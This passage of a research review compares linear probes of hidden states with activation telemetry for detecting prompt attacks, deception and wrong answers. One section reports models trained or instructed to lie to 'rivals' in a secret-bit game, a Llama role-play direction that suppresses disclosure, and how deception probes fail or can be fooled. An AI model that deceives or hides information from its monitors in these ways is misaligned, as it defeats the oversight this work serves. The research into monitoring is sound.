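Averaging fails because a short attack contributes only a few of the several hundred thousand token scores. Taking the highest scores finds the attacks but raises more false alarms, since a longer text has more chances to contain an outlier. The paper describes the attention probe as raising too many alarms on long prompts, but in these results it missed attacks instead.

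Training on long prompts fixed most of the problem but cost 22 times as much. The sliding-window design did almost as well after training only on short prompts, which suggests that the activations still contained the signal and that averaging had diluted it.

The sliding-window probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21% of the rewritten attacks. Combining the two, with the language model classifying only the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain, gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

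### Two labels that always agree

More varied data won't help if two different labels agree on every training example. Jayabahu (2026) calls this "perfect aliasing" in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and studies it in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and give a rival the opposite. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe can't rely on which letter the model is about to write.

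Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The true bit is always the answer the model should give, so a probe for the bit and a probe for the expected answer would have the same training labels and weights. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of $a$ for the bit has an AUROC of $1-a$ for the expected answer.

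A small example shows how this can make a truth probe fail completely. Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state encodes the true bit and the second encodes the expected answer, three times as strongly:

| User | True bit | Expected answer | Hidden state | Score, trained on allies | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
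| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

When the training data contains only allies, the difference of means is (2, 6), which relies mostly on the expected answer. It ranks the rival cases in reverse order, so its AUROC for the true bit is 0. When the training data contains both allies and rivals, the expected answer averages out, the difference of means is (2, 0), and the AUROC is 1. The hidden states are the same in both cases. Bürger and colleagues explain why truth probes fail on negations in the same way, with the word "not" in place of the rival.

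Jayabahu found this pattern in a Gemma-2-9B model trained with reinforcement learning to play the game. The model lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, over three training runs, the probe trained on allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases, and the probe trained on both averaged 1.000. The second score shows that the model had not lost the truth, although the first score alone might suggest that the model had lost or hidden it.

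Besides separating the labels, the mixed probe had the advantage of training on about twice as many examples, including rival cases with the correct bit marked. Jayabahu didn't test it with equal amounts of data. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe could be reading a copy of the prompt. In another version, where Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two queue lengths, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but the model lied less reliably in this version, so it doesn't fully reproduce the main result.

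Perfect aliasing might explain some of the AUROCs below 0.5 on other deception datasets, though Jayabahu didn't test this. The remedy is hard to apply because it requires labelled examples of the model lying, and someone monitoring a model that has never been caught in a lie may have none.

Training a new probe for each condition can also make a change in the probe look like a change in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, and for each version trained a probe on the ally cases and tested it on the rival cases. The AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under a separate instruction and then kept fixed, scored 0.875 to 1.000 on rival cases under all 14, so the low scores don't show that some instructions made the model hide the truth. Under one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both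 were perfect on ally cases.

But keeping the probe fixed isn't always better. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated bit to the queue-length version, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000. Reporting results for both fixed and newly trained probes makes it easier to tell whether the model's activations changed or only the probe did.

### Information the model may not use

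A probe can detect the right information without showing that the model uses it. A hidden state might contain a copy of something from the prompt that no later layer uses. Steering along the probe's direction can test for this. If the model's behaviour changes in a way that fits the label, the direction has at least some influence on that behaviour.

Jayabahu's mixed probe read the secret bit perfectly, but adding its direction to the hidden states of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the addition was 1.35 times as long as a typical hidden state. Jayabahu also measured how often a Gemma model that lied because of its instructions told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. Steering with the mixed probe's direction moved this rate between 37% and 52%. Steering with the direction trained only on allies moved it between 16% and 93%,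 even though that direction was the worse truth detector.

If steering fails, the model may still use the information at another layer or in a different form. In a Qwen model, adding the mixed direction at more than twice the typical length of a hidden state did raise the rate of truthful answers to 57% when the bit was 1.

Successful steering also doesn't prove that a direction represents the state it is named after. Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial, so the vector could have just pushed the model towards answering "1". The model would then have been more truthful when the bit was 1 and less truthful when it was 0, without any change in how it handled the truth. A better test would check both cases.

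A direction can also change behaviour through something that accompanies the named state. Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama with their role-play direction in 27 scenarios where the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. The average disclosure score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.20, and two random directions had no such effect. But the answers took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may have worked by changing how the model spoke. The same direction couldn't separate lies from honest denials when the wording was identical.

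Activation patching is closer to the model's ordinary processing than adding an artificial vector, because it copies a hidden state from one run into another. Cárdenas Piepereit required patching and a readout to agree before concluding that a model's hidden states contained the name of an object that the prompt described but did not name. Three small models met this requirement on all three types of description. However, the agreement depended on the method. A second readout stayed near chance, and patching a single token halfway through the network had only a weak effect. Copying the states of the whole description had the clearest effect, but this is close to giving the model the description itself.

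## Probes and telemetry compared on predicting wrong answers

Comparing probes with telemetry is most informative when both methods score the same answers from the same model. Several recent studies do this for detecting wrong answers, but most use a nonlinear classifier instead of a linear probe. Their results therefore mainly show which measurements contain the most useful information, and a linear probe might do somewhat worse.

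### Four kinds of signal from one forward pass

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, had Qwen3.5-9B answer questions from six datasets. They recorded four families of signals at each token:

| Family | What it records |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | The whole hidden state at layer 17, a layer chosen on validation data |
| Token probabilities | The written token's probability and surprisal, plus the entropy, top probability and margin |
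| Residual-stream contributions | The norm of each attention and feed-forward output, and how much it raises the written token's logit |
| Attention | How much attention each head pays from one part of the text to another, and how widely it spreads |

A probe takes the hidden states as input, and the other three feature families are telemetry. The telemetry isn't especially compact here, because the attention family has several numbers for every head in every layer.

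For each family, Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether the answer was correct from the signals at all the tokens. They used 30,000 training questions from three datasets, all of which required combining several facts. They tested the networks on 1,500 new questions from the same datasets and on three sets of simpler questions not used in training. A larger Qwen model labelled the answers, and human judgments matched 98 of the 100 labels checked.

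Hidden states were by far the best single family, but the three telemetry families together nearly caught up. These are the AUROCs when the model answered from memory:

| Signals | Same datasets | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| The three telemetry families | 0.832 | 0.900 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
| All four families | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |

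On new questions from the training datasets, telemetry and hidden states were practically tied. On the unfamiliar datasets, hidden states scored 0.017 to 0.041 higher, even though the telemetry score came from four networks combined and the hidden-state score from only one. One might have expected telemetry to do better on unfamiliar data, since its fixed measurements seem to leave less room for learning quirks of the training data.

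The tie may reflect the questions more than the signals. A text classifier given only the question and answer scored 0.831 on the same datasets, so the training questions must contain patterns that very different detectors can learn. On TriviaQA, its score fell to 0.765.

When the prompt included a passage with the relevant facts, hidden states predicted wrong answers better than telemetry in every comparison. Their AUROC was 0.929 on the training datasets, compared with 0.910 for telemetry, and was higher by 0.004 to 0.026 on the other three datasets.

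Telemetry did this well only because a trained network combined many measurements. Liu and colleagues also tested LLM-Check, an earlier detector that scores answers with individual statistics. When the model answered from memory, LLM-Check's entropy score had an AUROC of 0.716 on the training datasets, and its attention score had 0.496, which is no better than guessing. SAPLMA, the nonlinear truth classifier, scored 0.795 after retraining on the same data. Telemetry that involves no training is likely to score well below the 0.832 in the table.

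### What fusion adds

Combining all four families gave the best result, but it was only slightly better than using hidden states alone. The improvement was 0.005 on the training datasets when the model answered from memory. In a paired comparison on the unfamiliar datasets, the improvement was 0.016 to 0.021 on Natural Questions, with and without a passage. It was 0.019 on TriviaQA with a passage and 0.010 without, and at most 0.007 on PopQA.

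Liu and colleagues trained 15 networks, one for each combination of the four families, then added networks to the final detector one at a time until the validation score stopped improving. For answers from memory, the final detector had three networks, all of which received hidden states. A single network that received all four families did slightly worse than this detector on the unfamiliar datasets.

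Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to complementary signals. As evidence, they report that the weaker families correctly classified a third to a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector got wrong. A detector that guessed at random would do just as well. Liu and colleagues set each detector to flag as many answers as were actually wrong, which made its missed errors and false alarms equal in number. When the model answered from memory, 70.6% of its answers on the training datasets were wrong. A detector that flagged 70.6% of answers at random would catch 70.6% of the hidden-state detector's missed errors and clear 29.4% of its false alarms, so it would correctly classify exactly 50% of those answers on average.

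The small gains from fusion are better evidence that the families contain different information. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues helps explain why the gains are small. They replaced one family's inputs with their averages and counted how often the combined detector's prediction changed. Replacing hidden states changed 38.5% of predictions without a passage and 66.8% with one. Replacing a telemetry family changed only 3% to 12%, mostly in cases where the rest of the detector was close to the decision threshold.

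The most reliable telemetry family depended on whether the model had a passage. Without one, token probabilities were the most reliable, and 74.6% of the verdicts they changed were right. With a passage, residual-stream contributions were the most reliable at 89.7%, compared with 80.9% for attention and 58.3% for token probabilities.

Attention tended to mark answers as correct if they appeared word for word in the passage, whether or not they were right. When a wrong answer appeared in the passage, only 11% of the verdicts that attention changed were right on the training datasets, and none were right on Natural Questions or TriviaQA. This matters most on Natural Questions, where 45.1% of the wrong answers appeared in the passage. An attention statistic may be good at detecting that a model copied its answer from the passage, but that doesn't help predict wrong answers if the passage is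 misleading.

The ranking of probes and telemetry can also change with the model. Liu and colleagues repeated the work on a Gemma 4 model and retrained the detectors for it. One of them was Lookback Lens, a trained detector that uses only attention. These are its AUROCs and SAPLMA's when the prompt included a passage:

| Test questions | Qwen, SAPLMA | Qwen, Lookback Lens | Gemma, SAPLMA | Gemma, Lookback Lens |
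|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets | 0.892 | 0.851 | 0.908 | 0.948 |
| PopQA | 0.924 | 0.906 | 0.963 | 0.954 |
| Natural Questions | 0.847 | 0.777 | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| TriviaQA | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.939 | 0.971 |

The hidden-state classifier was better on all four test sets with Qwen but on only one with Gemma. Gemma often refused to answer, and refusals counted as wrong, so some of these detectors may have scored high partly because they recognised refusals. Even so, a result from one model is not enough to choose between the two methods for another model.

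### Answers that someone else wrote

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports a much larger advantage for probes. It is also one of the few comparisons that use a truly linear probe. Its linear probes had AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Methods that generate several answers and measure how much they vary never exceeded 0.541, and the best probe beat the best of these methods by at least 0.367 in every combination.

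However, the benchmarks, not the models, supplied the answers in this test, typically one right and one wrong answer to each question. The probe read the model's hidden state after the model had processed the supplied answer. The sampling methods had the model generate new answers from the question alone, so their scores could not depend on which supplied answer they were meant to judge. If both answers to a question get the same score, the AUROC will be about 0.5 however good the method is. The paper attributes the gap to this mismatch.

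Sampling methods did far better in Liu and colleagues' study, which tested detectors on the model's own answers. EigenScore, which never exceeded 0.529 on the supplied answers, had AUROCs of 0.689 to 0.819 on Qwen's answers from memory. On TriviaQA, the best sampling method reached 0.921 and beat the detector that combined all four families, though it needed ten extra generations per question. On Gemma, however, several sampling scores fell below 0.5, because its samples often repeated the same refusal or wrong answer.

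Attention entropy is a fairer comparison for the linear probes because it comes from the same forward pass over the supplied answer. On HaluEval-QA, where the prompt contains the relevant evidence, its AUROCs were 0.866 to 0.941, compared with at least 0.997 for the probes. On the other three datasets, its AUROCs were 0.489 to 0.774. The probes did better in every case, but they were trained on labelled answers, while attention entropy is a single average over heads and requires no training.

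On HaluEval-QA, attention entropy predicted wrong answers best at the first layer, which casts doubt on the paper's view that diffuse attention means unclear evidence. At that layer, entropy may mostly reflect the answer's length or its overlap with the evidence. The probes' near-perfect scores could have a similar explanation, since another language model wrote the wrong answers, possibly in a recognisable style.

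Nonlinear probes barely improved on linear ones in this study, which is some reason to think that linear probes would share the advantage Liu and colleagues found for hidden states. But Liu and colleagues' networks also combined information from many tokens, which a probe at a single position can't do.

### The path through the layers

Telemetry looks stronger when compared with output confidence. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) tested a set of geometric features on nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, everyday reasoning, dialogue and summaries.

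Eusebi and colleagues treated each layer's feed-forward update at the last token of the prompt as a step along a path. Their features describe how large each step is, whether it continues in the same direction as the previous one, and how direct the path is. For example, one feature divides the straight-line distance covered so far by the total length of the steps. It is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 if the steps cancel out.

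Two of the paper's eleven features are numerically identical, which leaves ten distinct features at every layer, or 320 telemetry values per answer for a 32-layer model. A sparse logistic regression, a linear classifier that sets many of its weights to zero, used these values and each value multiplied by the top probability.

Eusebi and colleagues scored it with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead of the AUROC. The AURC is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer, the two most confident answers and so on, up to the full set. Lower values are better. For example, if one of four answers is wrong and it is the least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, and the AURC is 0.06. If the wrong answer is the most confident, the error rates are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, and the AURC is 0.52. Unlike the AUROC, the AURC also depends on how many answers are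 wrong.

The classifier had a lower AURC than the top probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where the top probability did worst, and reached 0.22 for the smallest Llama model on general knowledge. Without the top probability as an input, the classifier still did better in 35 combinations. But it was trained on about 8,000 labelled answers from the same dataset, while the top probability requires no labels, so some of the gain could come from learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

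Eusebi and colleagues also trained a nonlinear probe on the raw hidden states of all layers. By their published scores, the probe had a lower (better) AURC than the geometric features in 35 of the 45 combinations, a higher one in nine, and the same one in the remaining combination. They count the features as matching or outperforming the probe in 24 combinations, but that count includes cases where the probe was better by up to 0.01.

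The size of the probe's lead depended on the task. On the dialogue and summary datasets, the probe did best in all 18 combinations, sometimes by a lot. For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, the AURC was 0.42 for the top probability, 0.21 for the geometric features and 0.13 for the probe. On the other three datasets, the probe and the features were usually within 0.01 of each other. The features therefore captured most of the useful information on only some tasks.

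One argument for using telemetry features anyway is that their weights are easier to interpret. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, errors on summaries were associated with large updates in the last quarter of the layers, while errors on reading comprehension were associated with sideways movement in the middle of the network. But because these patterns differ, a classifier trained on one task might not work on another. In preliminary tests on datasets left out of training, the features predicted errors better than the top probability in only some cases.

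In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a result more favourable to telemetry. Like Ali and colleagues, they measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at each layer, and they added statistics such as the rank of the token that the model eventually wrote. For most of their six models, these statistics had a higher AUROC than raw hidden states on both TriviaQA and MMLU. On TriviaQA, the statistics were also more accurate for the three Llama models, at 78% compared with 68% to 76% for hidden states, but hidden states were more accurate by one to three percentage points for the Gemma model and the two Qwen models.

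This comparison put hidden states at a disadvantage in two ways. The statistics came from every layer and token position, but each hidden state came from one layer and one token. The classifier was also a random forest, a collection of decision trees that split the data on one input at a time. Random forests work well on a list of meaningful statistics, but less well when the relevant information is a direction spread over thousands of coordinates, because no single coordinate carries much of the signal. A linear probe can add up these weak signals, so it might have done better on the same hidden states.

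### Telemetry in another language

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested how well telemetry transfers between English and Arabic. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in English and in an Arabic translation, along with HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. Six models wrote their own answers, and GPT-4o labelled them.

The measurements included how much the hidden states and attention changed between layers, along with summaries of the highest and lowest token probabilities. A small neural network then predicted whether each answer was a hallucination. These are its AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

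| Trained on | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Changing the language of the questions but not their content lowered the average AUROC by 0.12 to 0.14. The effect varied widely between models. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English answers scored 0.78 on Arabic ones, as good as a detector trained on Arabic. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, transfer gave AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.44 in the two directions, slightly worse than chance.

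These results include a correction for differences between the languages. Token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic, so Alansari and colleagues rescaled every feature separately in each language to follow the same bell curve. The rescaling needs no labels, but the detector can't score answers in a new language until it has a batch of them. Without such a correction, a fixed threshold on token probability would tend to flag Arabic answers because of their language.

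The HalluScore results need particular caution because the models got so few of its questions right. Phi-4-mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, matches what a detector would get by flagging all 206 test answers if only nine were right. In that case, a useless detector's AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so it is hard to learn much from Phi-4-mini's detector scoring 0.57 after training on HalluScore and 0.72 after training on Arabic TruthfulQA.

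Alansari and colleagues found that the most informative features were those derived from hidden states, specifically distances and similarities between layers rather than the hidden states themselves. Their main experiments don't include a probe on whole hidden states, so they don't show whether a probe would transfer better. Liu and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar datasets provide more direct evidence, and hidden states did better in those tests.

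### The scores side by side

The scores below are AUROCs unless marked otherwise. They are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different questions, labels and classifiers. "Shifted" means the detector was trained on other datasets or another language.

| Study | Model | Probe | Telemetry | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, from memory | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.834 (nonlinear) | 0.832 | In-domain |
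| Same | Same | 0.795–0.917 (nonlinear) | 0.754–0.900 | Shifted |
| Same, with a passage | Same | 0.929 (nonlinear) | 0.910 | In-domain |
| Same, with a passage | Same | 0.880–0.941 (nonlinear) | 0.854–0.937 | Shifted |
| *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* | Three models, 7–8 billion parameters | 0.904–1.000 (linear) | 0.489–0.941 (attention entropy) | In-domain, supplied answers |
| Eusebi and colleagues | Nine models, 3–72 billion parameters | Lower AURC in 35 of 45 cases (nonlinear) | Lower AURC in 9 of 45 cases | In-domain |
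| *LLM Microscope*, TriviaQA | Six models, 3–13 billion parameters | 68–79% accuracy (random forest) | 73–78% accuracy (random forest) | In-domain |
| Alansari and colleagues | Six models | Not compared | 0.57–0.83 | In-domain |
| Same | Same | Not compared | 0.43–0.86 | Shifted |

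## What remains once output confidence and visible text are accounted for

Reading a model's hidden states requires access to its internals, and training a probe also requires labelled examples. Output confidence takes less work to obtain, and reading the text takes almost none. A probe or an activation statistic is therefore worth the extra work only if it detects something that these sources miss. Its AUROC can't show whether it does, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 might only duplicate the information in output confidence, while one with 0.65 might catch errors that confidence misses.

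### Partial rank correlation

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much of a linear probe's signal remains after controlling for output confidence. The probe had to predict per-token loss, the surprisal of the token that came next in a Wikipedia article. Suppose the article says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. The model in the earlier example gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.08, so its loss on that token is about 2.5.

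Equally confident predictions can have very different losses, because some are right and others are wrong. The question is whether the hidden state helps identify which ones will be wrong.

A rank correlation replaces every value with its position in the ordering and then computes an ordinary correlation. A partial rank correlation also removes what a third quantity can explain. If $x$ is the probe's score, $y$ the loss and $z$ the output confidence, then

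$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose the probe's score has a rank correlation of 0.50 with loss and −0.60 with confidence, and confidence has a rank correlation of −0.70 with loss. Confidence alone would produce a correlation of 0.42 between the probe's score and loss. Subtracting this from 0.50 leaves 0.08, and dividing by √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.70²)) gives a partial correlation of 0.14. With several controls, one regression predicts the ranks of the probe scores from the ranks of the controls, and another predicts the ranks of the losses. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of errors.

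### GPT-2's probe after the controls

The probe's training labels already discounted confidence. For each token, a regression predicted the loss from the top probability and the norm of the hidden state, and the label recorded whether the actual loss was higher than predicted. But this regression removes only a straight-line relationship, so the probe could still learn some output confidence, and the results suggest that it learned a lot:

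| Controls | GPT-2, 124 million | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Pythia, 410 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Top probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Top probability and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Top probability, norm and output entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

In GPT-2, controlling for the top probability lowered the correlation by 44%. Adding the norm as a control made no further difference, but adding entropy lowered the remaining correlation by 27%, so the probe's predictions partly depended on the shape of the output distribution as well as its peak. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to zero, so the correlation of 0.211 that remained is unlikely to be due to chance.

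Across 14 models, controlling for the top probability and the norm removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%. The 57.7% mentioned at the start of this report comes from an earlier version of the study with 13 models. These figures don't control for entropy, which made a large difference in Qwen. With all three controls, Qwen's correlation fell by 84%.

Carmichael also trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the final layer's hidden state and used its predictions as another control. In GPT-2, a correlation of 0.140 remained, which Carmichael interprets as information that the output doesn't contain. The evidence is weaker in Qwen, where a correlation of 0.137 remained after controlling for the network's predictions but only 0.103 after controlling for entropy instead. A network that used everything in the output should have removed at least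 as much as entropy did.

Hand-made activation statistics did much worse than the probe. Carmichael tested four of them at layer 11 of GPT-2, controlling for the top probability and the norm:

| Readout | Partial rank correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| Sum of squared coordinates | −0.010 |
| Share of active coordinates | −0.057 |
| Entropy of the activations | −0.110 |
| Norm | −0.002 |
| Linear probe | 0.282 |

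The norm was one of the controls, so no signal could remain in it or in the sum of squares, which ranks tokens in the same order. The entropy of the activations kept a weak negative signal, which a detector can use by flagging low values instead of high ones.

The probe was also trained on labels, while each statistic was a single number with no training. A classifier trained on a long list of measurements, like the one that nearly matched hidden states in Liu and colleagues' study, might have retained more signal. The test covers only the smallest GPT-2 model and provides little evidence about telemetry that uses attention or compares several tokens. Output entropy is also a form of telemetry, and it accounted for much of what the probe found.

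### Models with little left to read

The signal that remained after controlling for the top probability and the norm varied greatly between models. The partial correlation was 0.21 to 0.28 in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and 0.313 in Mistral 7B. It was 0.286 in Llama 3.2 1B, but 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B. Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as a collapse, since random and poorly trained probes can score about that much. A nonlinear probe didn't recover the signal in Llama 3.2 3B.

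The best evidence that architecture matters comes from Pythia, a family of models that share their training data and most of their training method. Three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had partial correlations of 0.100 to 0.106, while the other six had 0.208 to 0.382. But architecture can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden-state width, yet the signal remained only in Mistral.

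The result may also depend on when training stops. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the partial correlation was 0.314 after 1,000 training steps, 0.113 after 32,000, 0.214 after 64,000 and 0.106 at the end. If training had stopped at 64,000 steps, this model would have scored slightly above the weakest of the six healthy ones.

Probes can also still be useful on a model that shows a collapse. Llama 3.1 8B is one of the collapsed models, yet the probe on its instruction-tuned version separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, perhaps partly by their style. That probe predicted a different label, and a model can lose one kind of readable information while keeping another.

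### Errors that only the probe catches

A partial correlation of 0.29 is hard to translate into practical value, so Carmichael also counted the errors that the probe flagged and output confidence missed. Each method flagged the 20% of answers it scored as most doubtful. Across three models and three question sets (SQuAD, MedQA and TruthfulQA), errors that only the probe caught made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors in seven of the nine combinations. The probes were trained only on Wikipedia text.

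Flagging answers at random would also catch some errors that confidence misses, so the probe's contribution is only what it adds beyond random flagging. On Wikipedia text, where an "error" meant a token with above-median loss, 14.9% of all errors were caught by GPT-2's probe but missed by confidence. With random flagging in place of the probe, the figure would have been 13.0%, so the probe added about two percentage points. When each method flagged only 10% of tokens, the figures were 10.8% and 8.1%, a difference of about three points.

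The study has no random baseline for the question sets, but we can roughly estimate one. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the Qwen model got 40% of answers wrong. Flagging the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence would catch at most half the errors, or a fifth if confidence were no better than chance. Flagging a random 20% of answers would then catch a fifth of the errors that confidence missed, which is 10% to 16% of all errors. The probe's 13.4% is in the middle of that range, so it isn't evidence that the probe helped.

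For confident falsehoods on TruthfulQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 in the three models. This is a serious limitation, since confident errors are the main reason to look beyond output confidence. These results may be due to training the probe on loss. Such a probe detects where the model is likely to assign the text a low probability, but a common misconception can have a high probability. For example, if a web page wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that assigns "Sydney" a high probability has a low loss on that page.

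One independent researcher did the study, and the largest model tested has 32 billion parameters. Its most useful contribution is probably the method. A high raw correlation between a probe's output and a model's errors is poor evidence that the probe adds information unless the analysis controls for confidence, and preferably for entropy too.

### Text-only baselines

A detector may also succeed by picking up something visible in the text. In Liu and colleagues' study, for example, a text classifier performed nearly as well as hidden states on familiar datasets. Without that baseline, hidden states would have seemed to add more than they did.

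Researchers can build such a baseline in several ways. TF-IDF counts the words in a text and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. A sentence-embedding model converts the text into a vector that represents its meaning. A language model can read the text and predict the label. The comparison is fair only if the baseline gets the same labelled examples as the detector and the researcher tries hard enough to make the baseline work.

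The forum post on reasoning styles in Llama 3.2 3B goes furthest in claiming that telemetry captures something beyond the text. It argues that the model's internal dynamics carry "computational signatures" of how it reasons, and that these are independent of what the text means.

### Three runs with Llama 3.2 3B

The author gave the model system prompts that asked for different ways of writing about simple topics, such as why the sky is blue. The measurements included output statistics, attention patterns, changes in the key-value cache and a compressed version of the residual stream. A random forest then predicted which prompt the model had received, always on topics absent from its training data. There were five prompts in each run, so guessing would give 20%. As a text baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 read the outputs and guessed the style:

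| Run | Styles | Internal measurements | Opus reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analytical, creative, uncertain, confident, emotional | 76% | 60% |
| 2 | Structured, associative, deliberative, compressed, pedagogical | 93% | 91% |
| 3 | Linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive, dialectical | About 70% | 28% (Socratic texts only) |

In the first run, the measurements separated "confident" from "uncertain" passes with 76.7% accuracy, mostly through output entropy and the top probability. Opus mistook 14 of the 15 uncertain texts for analytical ones. In the second run, headings and other formatting revealed the styles, and Opus did nearly as well as the classifier.

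The third run required ordinary paragraphs in every style to remove these clues. Attention and cache measurements then became the most useful. Dropping the cache measurements lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, while dropping the output statistics lowered it by only one. Socratic texts best supported the author's claim. The classifier identified about 65% of them, compared with 45% for TF-IDF and 28% for Opus, which mistook 12 of 18 for linear exposition.

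But TF-IDF reached 68% across all five styles, almost the same as the internal measurements. On contrastive texts it scored 95% to their 60%, because words such as "however" identified the style. The internal measurements led TF-IDF by 20 points on Socratic texts, but with so few texts per style, that is a difference of about four texts. Opus is an even weaker comparison than TF-IDF because it had no labelled examples to learn from.

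After the near-tie, the author ran a second comparison, training a small neural network to map texts with the same style close together, using one kind of input at a time. On new topics, accuracy was 78% with the internal measurements, 48% with sentence embeddings and 14% with TF-IDF. The author takes this as confirmation that the measurements are independent of meaning.

The words do contain information about style, because TF-IDF reached 68% on the same task with a different classifier. The network that scored 14% had memorised its training texts, and its accuracy was 86 points lower on new ones. The best measure of what the text reveals is the best text classifier available, which here was the one with 68%. The 78% may be too high, because it used only the attention and cache measurements, which the author chose after seeing that they worked best.

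The post's other evidence for independence has similar problems. A regression predicting the internal measurements from the text had a median $R^2$ of −1.11. Predicting the average every time would give about zero, so a large negative value is a sign of overfitting and doesn't establish that the text and the measurements are unrelated. Adding sentence embeddings to the internal measurements corrected five classifications but made four others wrong. The embeddings should have helped more if they held useful information that the measurements lacked, so this result suggests that the two overlap.

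The author acknowledges that the raw measurements are not independent of meaning. Texts with similar meanings also tended to have similar internal measurements, with a correlation of 0.40. Independence was supposed to appear only after the neural network had removed the effects of topic.

### Whether the classifier only recognises prompts

A commenter objected that the experiment might amount to giving a model two kinds of prompts and training a classifier on its activations to tell them apart. Different prompts will produce different activations, so the classifier's success would not show that it found anything independent of the prompts' meaning.

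The author replied that the classifier was always tested on new topics, that the styles looked alike on the page, and that text baselines did worse. Testing on new topics rules out memorising the subject matter, but the classifier could still have recognised the prompt, since the same five instructions appeared with every topic.

The prompt-swap test described at the start of this report addresses this more directly. In that test, a user message overrode a Socratic system prompt. If the classifier were detecting the Socratic prompt stored in the cache, it should have distinguished these passes from ordinary linear ones, but it did no better than chance.

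This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that any Socratic instruction in the cache triggers the classifier. But the user's instruction to write linearly was also in the cache, and the classifier could have produced the same result by detecting the instruction that the model was following. A failure to separate two small sets of texts could also come from a lack of data.

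A separate test suggests that at least some cache measurements and output statistics respond to different things. When the author changed only the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, output statistics identified the setting with 90% accuracy, while cache measurements were at chance. When the style changed, cache measurements reached 64% and output statistics were near chance. The cache measurements therefore picked up something related to the instructed style, though it may not go beyond what is in the instruction and the text.

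### The missing linear probe

The author also found that linear projections failed to group the texts by style, while a small nonlinear network succeeded. The author measured this grouping with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each text's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. Linear projections gave a negative score. The nonlinear network raised the score from near zero to 0.18 and classified 63% of texts correctly by their nearest neighbours.

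The linear projections received the telemetry measurements, not the model's full hidden states, so their failure reflects the shape of the data after compression. It doesn't show that telemetry detects a state that a linear probe can't, though such states are possible in principle, as an earlier section explained. The silhouette score also measures how compact the groups are. If two groups form long parallel bands, a linear classifier can separate them perfectly even though their silhouette score is low.

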